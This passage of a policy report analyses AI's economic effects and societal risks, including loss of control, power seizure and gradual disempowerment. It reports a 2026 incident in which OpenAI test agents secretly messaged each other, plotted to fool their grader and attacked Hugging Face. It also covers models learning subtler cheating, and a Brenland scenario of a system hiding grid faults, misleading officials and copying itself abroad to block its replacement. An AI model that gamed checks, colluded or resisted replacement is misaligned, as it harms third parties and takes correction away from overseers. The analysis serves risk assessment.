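- **Missing data.** Some questions depend on measurements that nobody has made. More intelligence helps to decide what to measure, and then someone has to build the instrument.
- **Complexity.** As with weather forecasts, a large increase in ability may bring only slightly better predictions.
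- **Human rules and consent.** Patients can refuse to join a trial, and a regulator can insist that a person sign off each decision.
- **Physical law.** No amount of intelligence lets a signal travel faster than light.

Only the last of these is absolute. Amodei expects intelligence to provide ways around the others over time. Researchers might replace some animal tests with simulations, for example, or persuade a regulator to accept earlier signs that a drug works. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks human failings and existing institutions and laws are tighter constraints. If he is right, a government could speed up science considerably by changing its rules, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

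Amodei is still very optimistic about biology. He estimates that powerful AI could make discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects such claims. In the bottleneck calculation where workers don't move to other tasks, a tenfold gain requires AI to take over 90% of the work. But even if thinking had taken no time, the medicine project would still have taken half as long as it did.

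Both figures can be right, because a laboratory that can't finish each project faster may still run more projects at once. With ten times as many laboratories, staff and volunteers, ten times as many medicines could arrive each year after the initial wait. The estimate is harder to defend where discoveries build on each other. Suppose 50 years of biology contained five major steps, and each step required the results of the previous one and at least three years of experiments. Those steps would take at least 15 years, however clever the researchers were.

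In *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objects that Amodei has no reason to assume progress will stop at the level of the best human experts. Systems far above that level might find shortcuts he hasn't considered, but they would still face the same five limits. Amodei applies this reasoning to AI that improves AI as well, and expects its effect to be smaller than people imagine.

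### What protein-structure prediction has sped up

AlphaFold is a useful test because AI solved one step of biology so well. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published predicted structures, of varying quality, for more than 200 million proteins. Experimenters had worked out roughly 200,000 over the previous half-century, so biologists gained about a thousand times as many within a few years.

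Predictions of protein shapes have clearly made some work faster. A biologist who once needed months of laboratory work to learn a protein's approximate shape can now look it up in minutes, then use it to interpret blurred experimental images or decide which part of the protein to study. The gain is largest for proteins that nobody would have paid to study.

But the supply of new medicines hasn't grown anywhere near a thousandfold. Researchers can't tell from a predicted shape whether blocking the protein would help patients, whether a drug would damage the liver, or how to recruit volunteers for a trial. Many proteins also change shape when another molecule attaches to them, and a single predicted structure may not show this.

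It is too early to measure the full effect on medicine. A drug project that started with a structure published in 2022 would probably still be in development, so annual drug approvals reflect little of the effect so far. Structures may also matter more in fields with fewer steps between a structure and a product. In industrial enzyme design, for example, a researcher can test a new molecule in days and doesn't need a clinical trial.

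### What happened when programmers got general systems

Programming provides the best evidence on general systems, because programmers adopted them early and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covers three generations of tools: programs that suggest the next few words of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete tasks alone.

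The number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, rose by 40% with the first generation, 140% with the first two and 180% with all three. The gains shrank as the work came closer to a finished product:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes | 2.5 times |
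| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks, since people still review the code and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is lower than Jones and Tonetti's. In the bottleneck calculation, an elasticity of 0.25 means automating half of all tasks would raise output by only 26% if workers did not move to the remaining tasks.

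The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier, rather than assigning the tools at random. Some people may start using an agent just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate the effect. To guard against this, the researchers checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The study could also miss part of the gain, because a release might now contain more features than it used to, and the researchers could judge the quality of software only indirectly.

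They also examined four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either many of them are poor, or users need time to find the good ones.

Other measurements also show output rising more slowly than AI use. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions (small units of code) in the United States. According to the summary of their data, this has raised programmers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) shows that an older trend can easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. Software packages created after ChatGPT's release received about 13 updates in their first year, up from 6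 for those created in 2014, but the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

The effect is also becoming harder to measure by experiment. METR, whose 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers about 20% slower, began a larger study that August. So many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI that METR considers the new results unreliable. It thinks the refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is, since the people who benefit most are the least willing to work without it.

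### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a well-known explanation for the gap between what AI can do and its effect on the economy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and expect it to have profound effects that unfold over decades. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and a more capable model mainly speeds up the first.

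Safety is one of those limits. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for detecting sepsis that performed well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Learning from the real world can also be slow. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, partly because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

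Narayanan and Kapoor agree that more general AI reduces the work of building each new product, and give translation as an example. They don't think this has happened in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences and the work is hard to simulate. They also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, so they show that the gap can be wide but are weaker evidence of its size today.

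In a follow-up guide in September 2025, *AI as Normal Technology*, the two researchers argued that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly, and explained that they don't expect those abilities to stop improving. A disappointing new model therefore shouldn't count in favor of their view, nor a breakthrough against it. Their position is consistent, but only evidence about use and output can test it. They also say that improving a system's design can't remove obstacles outside it. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

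The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. A general system can spread this way because people can consult it as they would a colleague, without installing special software or redesigning their work. The group also points out that teenagers learn to drive in months, so a future AI that learned as efficiently from experience wouldn't need twenty years on the road.

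The reply is convincing about how quickly people can *start* using a general system, which is another advantage of generality. It is less convincing about output, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan counts as a user but may see the same number of patients as before. The point about driving is stronger because it concerns a specific improvement that would weaken one of the limits on speed.

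AI Futures Project adds that AI can matter without spreading everywhere. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few legal obstacles to using their own models, so slow adoption in hospitals is poor evidence of how quickly those companies will change. Even so, a discovery made inside an AI company still has to pass through laboratories, factories and regulators before it raises output elsewhere.

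Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. Few people would call that normal. This is a fair objection to the title, but it barely weakens the argument, which is about how a technology spreads rather than how strange it is.

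In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan applied their argument about slow adoption to jobs and economic output but not to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adapt. This distinction matters more to the risk office. Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but thought the risks might justify extraordinary government action. They prefer to make society more resilient, and argue that restrictions on releasing AI tend to burden companies that haven't caused the harm.

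Jones (2026) makes a similar point with the bottleneck model in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers, because breaking one essential link can stop a whole chain. A system that excelled only at software could help a criminal attack the financial system long before AI had raised output much. The office therefore can't treat weak economic growth as evidence that AI poses little risk.

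### Why benchmark gains are not economic gains

When a model's test score rises sharply, analysts often predict a similar rise in productivity. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* describes an earlier error in this reasoning, which is to infer a broad ability from a narrow test. If a system solves olympiad mathematics problems, concluding that it reasons like an expert mathematician requires more evidence, and concluding that it will make engineers more productive requires more still.

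Suppose a model's score on a test of reviewing contracts rises from 60% to 90%. An analyst might announce that lawyers will become 50% more productive. With invented but plausible figures, the calculation looks like this:

- Lawyers spend 20% of their time reviewing contracts.
- The model can handle half of those contracts.
- It saves 60% of the time on each one, after a lawyer has checked its work.

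The saving is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6% of a lawyer's time. If 30% of law firms use the model, the profession gains about 2%. If legal services make up 1% of the economy, national output rises by about 0.02%. The test score affects only some of these numbers, and an analyst has to study law firms to get the others.

Impressive demonstrations need the same care. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built a computer operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't said how many attempts it took to write. Students often build simple operating systems, so the agents might have copied existing code, and Google didn't report checking for this. The researchers accept that the project is further evidence that agents can work for long periods with little help. But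 a software company can learn little from the price about what it would pay for a reliable product.

Analysts can just as easily underestimate the economic effect of a small gain in test scores. Suppose a report takes an hour to write without AI. If AI drafts it in one minute and someone spends 30 minutes checking it, the office produces about twice as many reports. If the share of drafts without a serious error then rises from 98% to 99.9%, the test score barely changes, but the office may trust the system enough to stop checking. Each report would then take one minute, and the office could produce 60 times as many as it did without AI. An analyst who wants early warning of a large economic effect should therefore track how much of AI's work people still check, and why.

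## The factors that decide the effects on society

An AI system's effects on society depend on what the system pursues, who controls it, whether it has rivals and how quickly it changes things. They also depend on what it has access to, how good society's defences are, how much institutions still need people, and whether people can undo a mistake. The same system might help doctors cure diseases in one country and help a dictator track his opponents in another. Estimating how much AI could speed up research or production is therefore not enough to predict who would benefit, or whether people would still be in charge afterwards.

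The worst outcomes differ in who ends up with power. In a *loss of control*, AI systems pursue goals of their own and nobody can stop them. In a *seizure of power*, the AI obeys, and a person or small group uses it to rule everyone else. In *gradual disempowerment*, institutions come to depend on AI instead of people, who slowly lose influence without anyone taking power by force. A precaution against one outcome can make another more likely, so the risk office should record them separately.

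### What people could gain

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, list what would make politics unusual if superintelligence were coming this century. They ask in which direction any government, whatever its ideology, should shift from the policies it already favours. Their list starts with opportunity. Machines that could do nearly all human work, including research, might extend healthy life, enrich everyday experience and eventually let civilisation spread beyond Earth. They want humanity to reach this potential at some point, preferably in time for people alive today to enjoy it.

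Given that preference, delay has a downside. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean six million more deaths, the same expected loss as a 0.075% chance of killing all eight billion people. On these figures, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, but not if it didn't reduce the risk at all. Including future generations in the calculation would favour caution, and including benefits other than longer life would favour speed. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore explain how they would use the time.

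MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect similar gains, as well as better cooperation and more competent government. They argue that even with well-aligned systems, societies would face new weapons, attempts to seize power by whoever controls superintelligence, disputes about resources in space, and the question of what rights digital minds should have. They therefore reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, so that we either fail and lose everything or succeed and let AI solve our other problems. AI could also make public debate better informed or badly distort it.

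### What the systems pursue

Greater ability makes a system more useful if its goals match what its users intend, but harder to correct if they don't.

Paul Christiano helped invent the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three public talks in Toronto, the Hinton Lectures, speaking only for himself. According to the version he published with Wiblin, he thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

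An example with invented numbers shows why developers might miss this. A model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks, obviously on 80 and subtly on 20. Testers catch 80% of the obvious cheating and 20% of the subtle kind, or 68 cases in all. The developers then retrain the model with penalties for cheating. The obvious cheating disappears, but half of it comes back in a subtle form, so the model now cheats subtly on 60 tasks and the testers catch 12. Detected cheating has fallen by 82%, but actual cheating has fallen by only 40%, and undetected cases have risen from 32 to 48.

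A falling rate of detected cheating is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more honest. The office can learn more from tests that use tasks the examiners know are impossible. An honest system will report that it failed, and any apparent success must be the result of cheating.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of this kind by accident. While it was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI and reported what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

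OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be exploited in the permitted way. Roughly 1,200 agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Together they looked for a way to fool the program that would mark their work. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how that program worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

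The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of first making contact, the agents had worked out a way to produce the answers, but they assumed that the marking program would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI's program made no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting what they already had.

The investigators found a surprising amount of cooperation. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes these agents as "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". That may make the behaviour sound nobler than it was, since agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their computing budget left, and reminded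 at least one that it had no score to lose. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the behaviour.

At the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the message board took part. At least one agent refused because it judged the attack malicious. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked what that agent was called so that people could honour it.

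The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a score against explicit instructions, harm a third party in the process, and recruit other agents to help. It is much weaker evidence that they would try to take power. Christiano thinks events followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The investigators found that when the agents planned to falsify records, they meant to deceive the marking program, not people. Cotra, who gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot. According to Mother Jones, she also wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full takeover. Nobody has a scale for measuring how close the incident came to one, and the two steps Christiano found missing may be the largest.

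The investigation had limits too. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI set its terms and limited it to one week. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or which part of their training caused the behaviour. There were so many records that the three investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. The model made errors and often accepted the agents' account of events, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the findings may not apply to the systems people use at work.

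Before the report appeared, METR had proposed deeper investigations, in which outsiders would try to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). That would help the office more than another count of incidents, because a fault in one unusual test is less worrying than a fault in the standard way of training agents.

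### Who controls the systems, and how many there are

An obedient AI system is only as safe as the people it obeys. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse an order or warn the public. Suppose a coup needs 100 helpers and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of the helpers, the chance rises to 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Plotters choose their helpers carefully, so the real difference would be smaller, but using AI would still leave fewer people who might stop the coup.

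Some critics think the only danger that matters comes from the people who control AI. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says that superintelligence isn't coming and that the risk lies in "the technofascists". She may be right about that danger even if superintelligence is coming. Governments and companies can already use AI for mass surveillance and manipulation, and a more capable system that obeyed them would give them more power.

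Outsiders can partly observe who has control. They can ask a developer how many people can change a leading model's instructions without anyone else's approval, and whether the developer records such changes. They can also count how many organisations have access to models close to the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse want that number to stay high, both within and across countries.

With several developers, it is harder for any one of them to seize power, but more of them could make a disastrous mistake. If five developers each have a 10% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Competition may also raise each developer's risk. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers in a race may invest less in safety and accept fewer delays for testing.

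Meta's Alexandr Wang argued in November that the whole industry would probably have to change course to avoid a "handover" of society to AI. The statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down. Each company has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

Competing systems might still limit the damage by restraining each other. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely on this, because copies of two models cooperated instead of reporting each other. But both models came from OpenAI, and systems with different owners and goals might behave differently.

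Bostrom and colleagues consider a more drastic remedy if cooperation fails, in which one actor gains a large enough lead to stabilise the world. That actor could stop a reckless rival or prevent the spread of a cheap weapon able to destroy humanity, but it would also be ideally placed to seize power. The office should find out who could remove a single leader before treating that leader as a safeguard.

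### The pace of change

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of the past hundred years happening in ten. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

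If technology advanced ten times as fast, people wouldn't think, argue or learn ten times as fast to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century of ordinary technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A parliament that took two years to pass a law would face twenty years' worth of new technology, at today's pace, by the time it voted.

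Fast progress would bring cures and cheap energy sooner, so it isn't necessarily worse overall. AI advisers could help officials understand new developments more quickly. But some agreements are only feasible in advance. Companies and countries may accept a plan to share power while each is unsure who will be ahead, but once one has a commanding lead, it has much less reason to sign.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports a recent example from Christiano of how fast AI is advancing. On a test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, AI systems completed fewer than 2% acceptably a year earlier and now complete around 40%. The office can compare this pace with its own government's by recording how long the government takes to notice a problem, agree on a response and put it into effect.

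### Access and defences

A system with a good plan still needs the means to carry it out. It could use money to hire people and rent computers, and it could affect the physical world directly if it controlled laboratories and machines. The benefits depend on the same access, because a vaccine design helps nobody until a laboratory makes the vaccine. A government that kept AI away from every laboratory would therefore give up many of the gains.

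The office can measure what people permit AI to do, for example by counting the firms that let agents make payments without approval, order biological materials or operate machinery. These counts understate real access, because a capable agent can obtain more access than its owner grants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to use the login details they found.

In his second lecture, Christiano explained how AI might gain the upper hand through hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that within four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything. He also sees risks in not using such systems while others do. So a cautious army or bank might give its AI more access than it thinks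 wise because its rivals already have.

Christiano defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems decide what happens on Earth and a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He believes there is a high risk of this within three years and some risk within a year. If companies built AI by the fastest and easiest route, he would expect "something like a coin flip". That is not his overall forecast, because he doesn't expect them to take that route, and he hopes the real probability is much lower. He stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. In September, according to Infobae, he estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three.

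Good defences can turn a disaster into an inconvenience. AI that finds flaws in software can also draft repairs, as it did for the Linux kernel, so the same skill can help attackers or defenders. Who benefits often depends on the slowest human step. If criminals need three days to exploit a newly published flaw and a hospital needs thirty to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for 27 days, however quickly the AI wrote it. The time organisations take to install repairs is therefore a useful measure of defence, and governments can collect it now. There is no equivalent measure for weapons that can't be defended against, and Bostrom and colleagues fear that superintelligence could make such weapons easy to discover.

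Better security at AI companies would also make it easier to slow down. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano worries that a company might build a very powerful system, decide to hold it back for safety, and then have it stolen. A careful developer could then be waiting while a less careful one used the stolen copy.

### How far institutions still need people, and whether they can turn back

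People have influence partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* that this influence could fade as AI takes over the work, even if no system rebels and nobody plans it. David Duvenaud, a coauthor, appears in the 2025 podcast *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

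Every step may look sensible to the people who take it. A ministry lets AI assess benefit claims because it is cheaper and makes fewer errors, and the officials who did that work retire. Companies replace most of their staff, so the government collects less tax from wages and more from the owners of AI. The government then has less to gain from keeping the population healthy and educated, and more to lose from annoying a few large firms.

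Pensioners are a counterexample to the strongest version of this argument. Most do no paid work, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote. Legal rights can preserve people's influence after the economy no longer depends on their labour. But governments respect those rights partly because large numbers of people can strike, protest or refuse to carry out orders, and automation would weaken strikes and refusals in particular.

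The same change could also set people free. If they owned a share of what AI produced and could still vote out their government, they would keep an income and a say in how they are governed after losing their jobs. Gradual disempowerment therefore results mainly from automation arriving before people have some other source of power.

The office can track what share of tax revenue comes from wages and how often officials overrule AI recommendations. A fall in the second figure is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the AI has improved or that officials have stopped paying attention. A supervisor can tell these apart by adding deliberate errors to the recommendations and counting how many the officials catch.

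Dependence on AI also decides whether people can reverse a mistake. A hospital that hands its scheduling to AI should know how long it would take to go back, who would have to agree, and whether any staff would still know how to do the scheduling themselves. It can find out by working without the system for one day each year. If managers cancel the exercise because it would be too disruptive, that suggests the hospital would struggle to go back.

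### One system in two countries

Two hypothetical countries, Aldia and Brenland, buy the same superintelligent system. The system hides failures when it expects that nobody will notice them. This flaw comes from its training, which rewarded it for passing checks.

| Factor | Aldia | Brenland |
|---|---|---|
| What the system pursues | Testers search for hidden failures and have the flaw corrected | Testers count only the failures that routine checks catch |
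| Who controls it | Changes need the approval of a company, a regulator and a court | The president's office can change its instructions alone |
| Rivals | Neighbouring countries share safety standards | The government fears that a rival will get ahead |
| Pace | New uses begin after a year of trials | New uses begin every month |
| Access | People approve payments and laboratory orders | The system has its own accounts and runs factories |
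| Defences | Organisations install software repairs within days | Repairs take months |
| Need for people | Trained staff can still run essential services | Staff have left and training has stopped |
| Turning back | Operators practise working without the system | Nobody has tried it |

In Aldia, the system designs a heart drug, and an outside laboratory repeats the safety tests. The new results don't match the originals, and investigators discover that the system invented some of its data. The developer spends eight months correcting the flaw, while patients wait for treatments they might otherwise have had. Afterwards the government gradually gives the system more access. Ten years later, several common diseases are curable, people work shorter weeks, and a public fund pays everyone a share of the profits.

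Within a year, the system runs Brenland's electricity grid. Reports of faults lower its score, so it stops reporting small ones. An engineer notices, and the government decides to install a replacement. The replacement would reveal the hidden faults, so the system obstructs it by giving officials misleading cost estimates, interfering with the monitoring and copying itself onto rented computers abroad. The government could shut down the data centres, but hospitals and water pumps now depend on them and nobody remembers how to run the grid by hand, so it cancels the replacement. Although the system never set out to rule the country, from then on it decides what the government can do.

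Changing one factor could alter either ending. If Brenland had corrected only the flaw, an ambitious president would have had a perfectly obedient system and few people able to refuse his orders. If it had kept its grid operators, the shutdown might have caused only a difficult week. If Aldia had feared a rival as much as Brenland did, it might have skipped the outside tests. The office should therefore look for dangerous combinations, such as wide access together with no trained staff, before it scores any factor separately.

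### Whether people would have many chances to stop

Brenland's government had several opportunities to change course, and some writers think any real society would use them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues develop this objection in most detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They observe that species usually die out because others compete with them for resources, hunt them or change their environment, and argue that AI can't do any of this on its own. It depends on people for energy, chips and data centres, much as we depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would presumably protect us.

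A superintelligence could do without people only if the whole economy were automated, from mining to the repair of power stations. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they regard every major step as a "natural checkpoint" where people could intervene. Governments could also refuse to put AI in charge of weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction but don't think the risk should be a global priority.

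Pinker gives a shorter version of this argument, writing about a malevolent, all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" that nobody can switch off: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes him and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. It replies to this line of argument by separating the checkpoints before superintelligence exists from those after it.

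They think the later checkpoints would probably fail. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and break into networks. It could foresee a shutdown attempt and back itself up, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. They find the earlier checkpoints more promising, but only if people recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and competition rewards companies that play down the danger. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading laboratory joined.

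Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing about the later checkpoints than about the earlier ones. They infer much of a superintelligence's power from Bostrom's definition, which they read as including persuasion and planning. But a system can be far better than people at persuasion and still fail to persuade a particular official, and hacking can't create a chip factory where none exists. Richards and colleagues are right that physical dependence is a limit, and it remains one in 2026.

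But that dependence protects people mainly from extinction. A farmer depends on his cows and keeps them alive, but they don't decide what happens on the farm. A system that needed people to maintain its power stations would have a reason to keep those people working, and perhaps to control them. The system in Brenland depended on people throughout.

Having several checkpoints also provides less protection than it seems to if a single cause could disable them all. Suppose there are five and people have an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous system at each. If the checkpoints are independent, all five fail only 0.03% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that one cause, such as fear of a rival or a failure to recognise the danger, disables all of them, the chance that the system passes all five rises to slightly over 10%, about 300 times higher. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether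 the checkpoints would fail for the same reasons. Richards and colleagues don't examine this possibility, and the two obstacles that Swoboda and colleagues identify, recognition and cooperation, could affect every checkpoint.

The events of 2026 support both sides to some extent. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman argued that security failures would do harm short of extinction and give people a chance to stop. Shapira replied that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies with a "big red button". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring, as Korman would have expected. Companies can evidently change course after a sufficiently embarrassing failure, though none joined the pause in 2023.

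The weeks before the attack are less encouraging, because OpenAI reached a checkpoint and stopped, but then continued before it understood what the agents were doing. Agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages during training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, repaired the weakness it had found and replaced the affected software, which erased the agents' messages. On 7 July it approved a restart. By the following afternoon agents had found another way to communicate, and three days later hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

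Pinker's advice has the same weakness. Nobody at OpenAI decided to build agents that would attack another company, so nobody had the chance to decide against it. A checkpoint works only if people can tell that they have reached it, someone has the authority to order a stop, and the country can withstand the consequences of stopping while others continue. The office can name a person and set a test for each of these conditions now. If it can't find anyone to name, it shouldn't count the checkpoint as a safeguard.

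## Comparing the harm narrower systems could do

In Brenland a superintelligence took control away from the government, but someone could also use much weaker AI to help cause a catastrophe. If that danger is closer and about as large, the risk office has less reason to rank superintelligence first. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, makes this case most directly in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He concludes that concerns about superintelligence are "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous".

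### Dangerous equipment in human hands

Sotos distinguishes a *central system*, which does the thinking, from the *peripheral systems* through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and words. An intelligence needs peripheral systems to harm anyone, and with powerful ones even an ordinary mind can do enormous harm. Stalin wasn't superintelligent, but he killed a million people in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security apparatus. He couldn't have done so in Switzerland, where he would have had no such apparatus. Great harm doesn't even require intelligence, since an asteroid can destroy a civilisation.

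People already control equipment that could end civilisation, so a superintelligence would be one more agent able to use it. Sotos expects malicious people to cause such harm first, with the help of "savant" software, his term for narrow AI and for simpler programs such as pocket calculators. Bostrom described a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into producing it. Sotos finds the story consistent but thinks people with specialised software could do the same sooner.

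He therefore recommends assuming the worst about whoever is in charge and limiting the damage the equipment can do. The United States has spent decades building safeguards against an unauthorised nuclear launch, and they would obstruct a machine as well as a rogue officer. Even a brilliant plan may need materials that take months to produce, which gives people time to interfere. This is good advice whichever threat comes first, and it gives a reason to think that some defence against a superintelligence is possible.

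His claim about the order of events is weaker. He argues that excellent biology software must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at biology along with everything else. That shows only that the software can't come after superintelligence. General models have learned biology, law and programming from the same training, so they could become superhuman at biology and most other fields at nearly the same time.

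### A simplified version of his calculation

Sotos supports his conclusion with a mathematical model, and a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose *N* people are each able to cause the collapse of civilisation, and each has a probability *p* of doing so within some period, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A superintelligence with its own probability *q* makes a difference only if nobody else has caused a collapse, so it adds:

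*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

The table uses invented values of 0.0001 for *p* and 0.01 for *q*.

| People able to cause collapse | Risk from people alone | Risk the superintelligence adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 percentage point |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 points |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 points |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 0.007 points |

In the last row, a superintelligence adds little risk because civilisation is almost certain to collapse even without one. Anyone who uses this argument to dismiss superintelligence also has to accept the 99.3% chance of collapse. If governments followed Sotos's advice and cut the number of dangerous people from 50,000 to 1,000, the risk added by a superintelligence would, under the model, become more than a hundred times larger, making work on that risk more valuable.

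In his own version, Sotos calculates how long civilisation would probably last. If 3,000 biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending it every year, the median is 231 years, and adding one more person or machine with the same chance shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and the same addition shortens it by less than seven hours.

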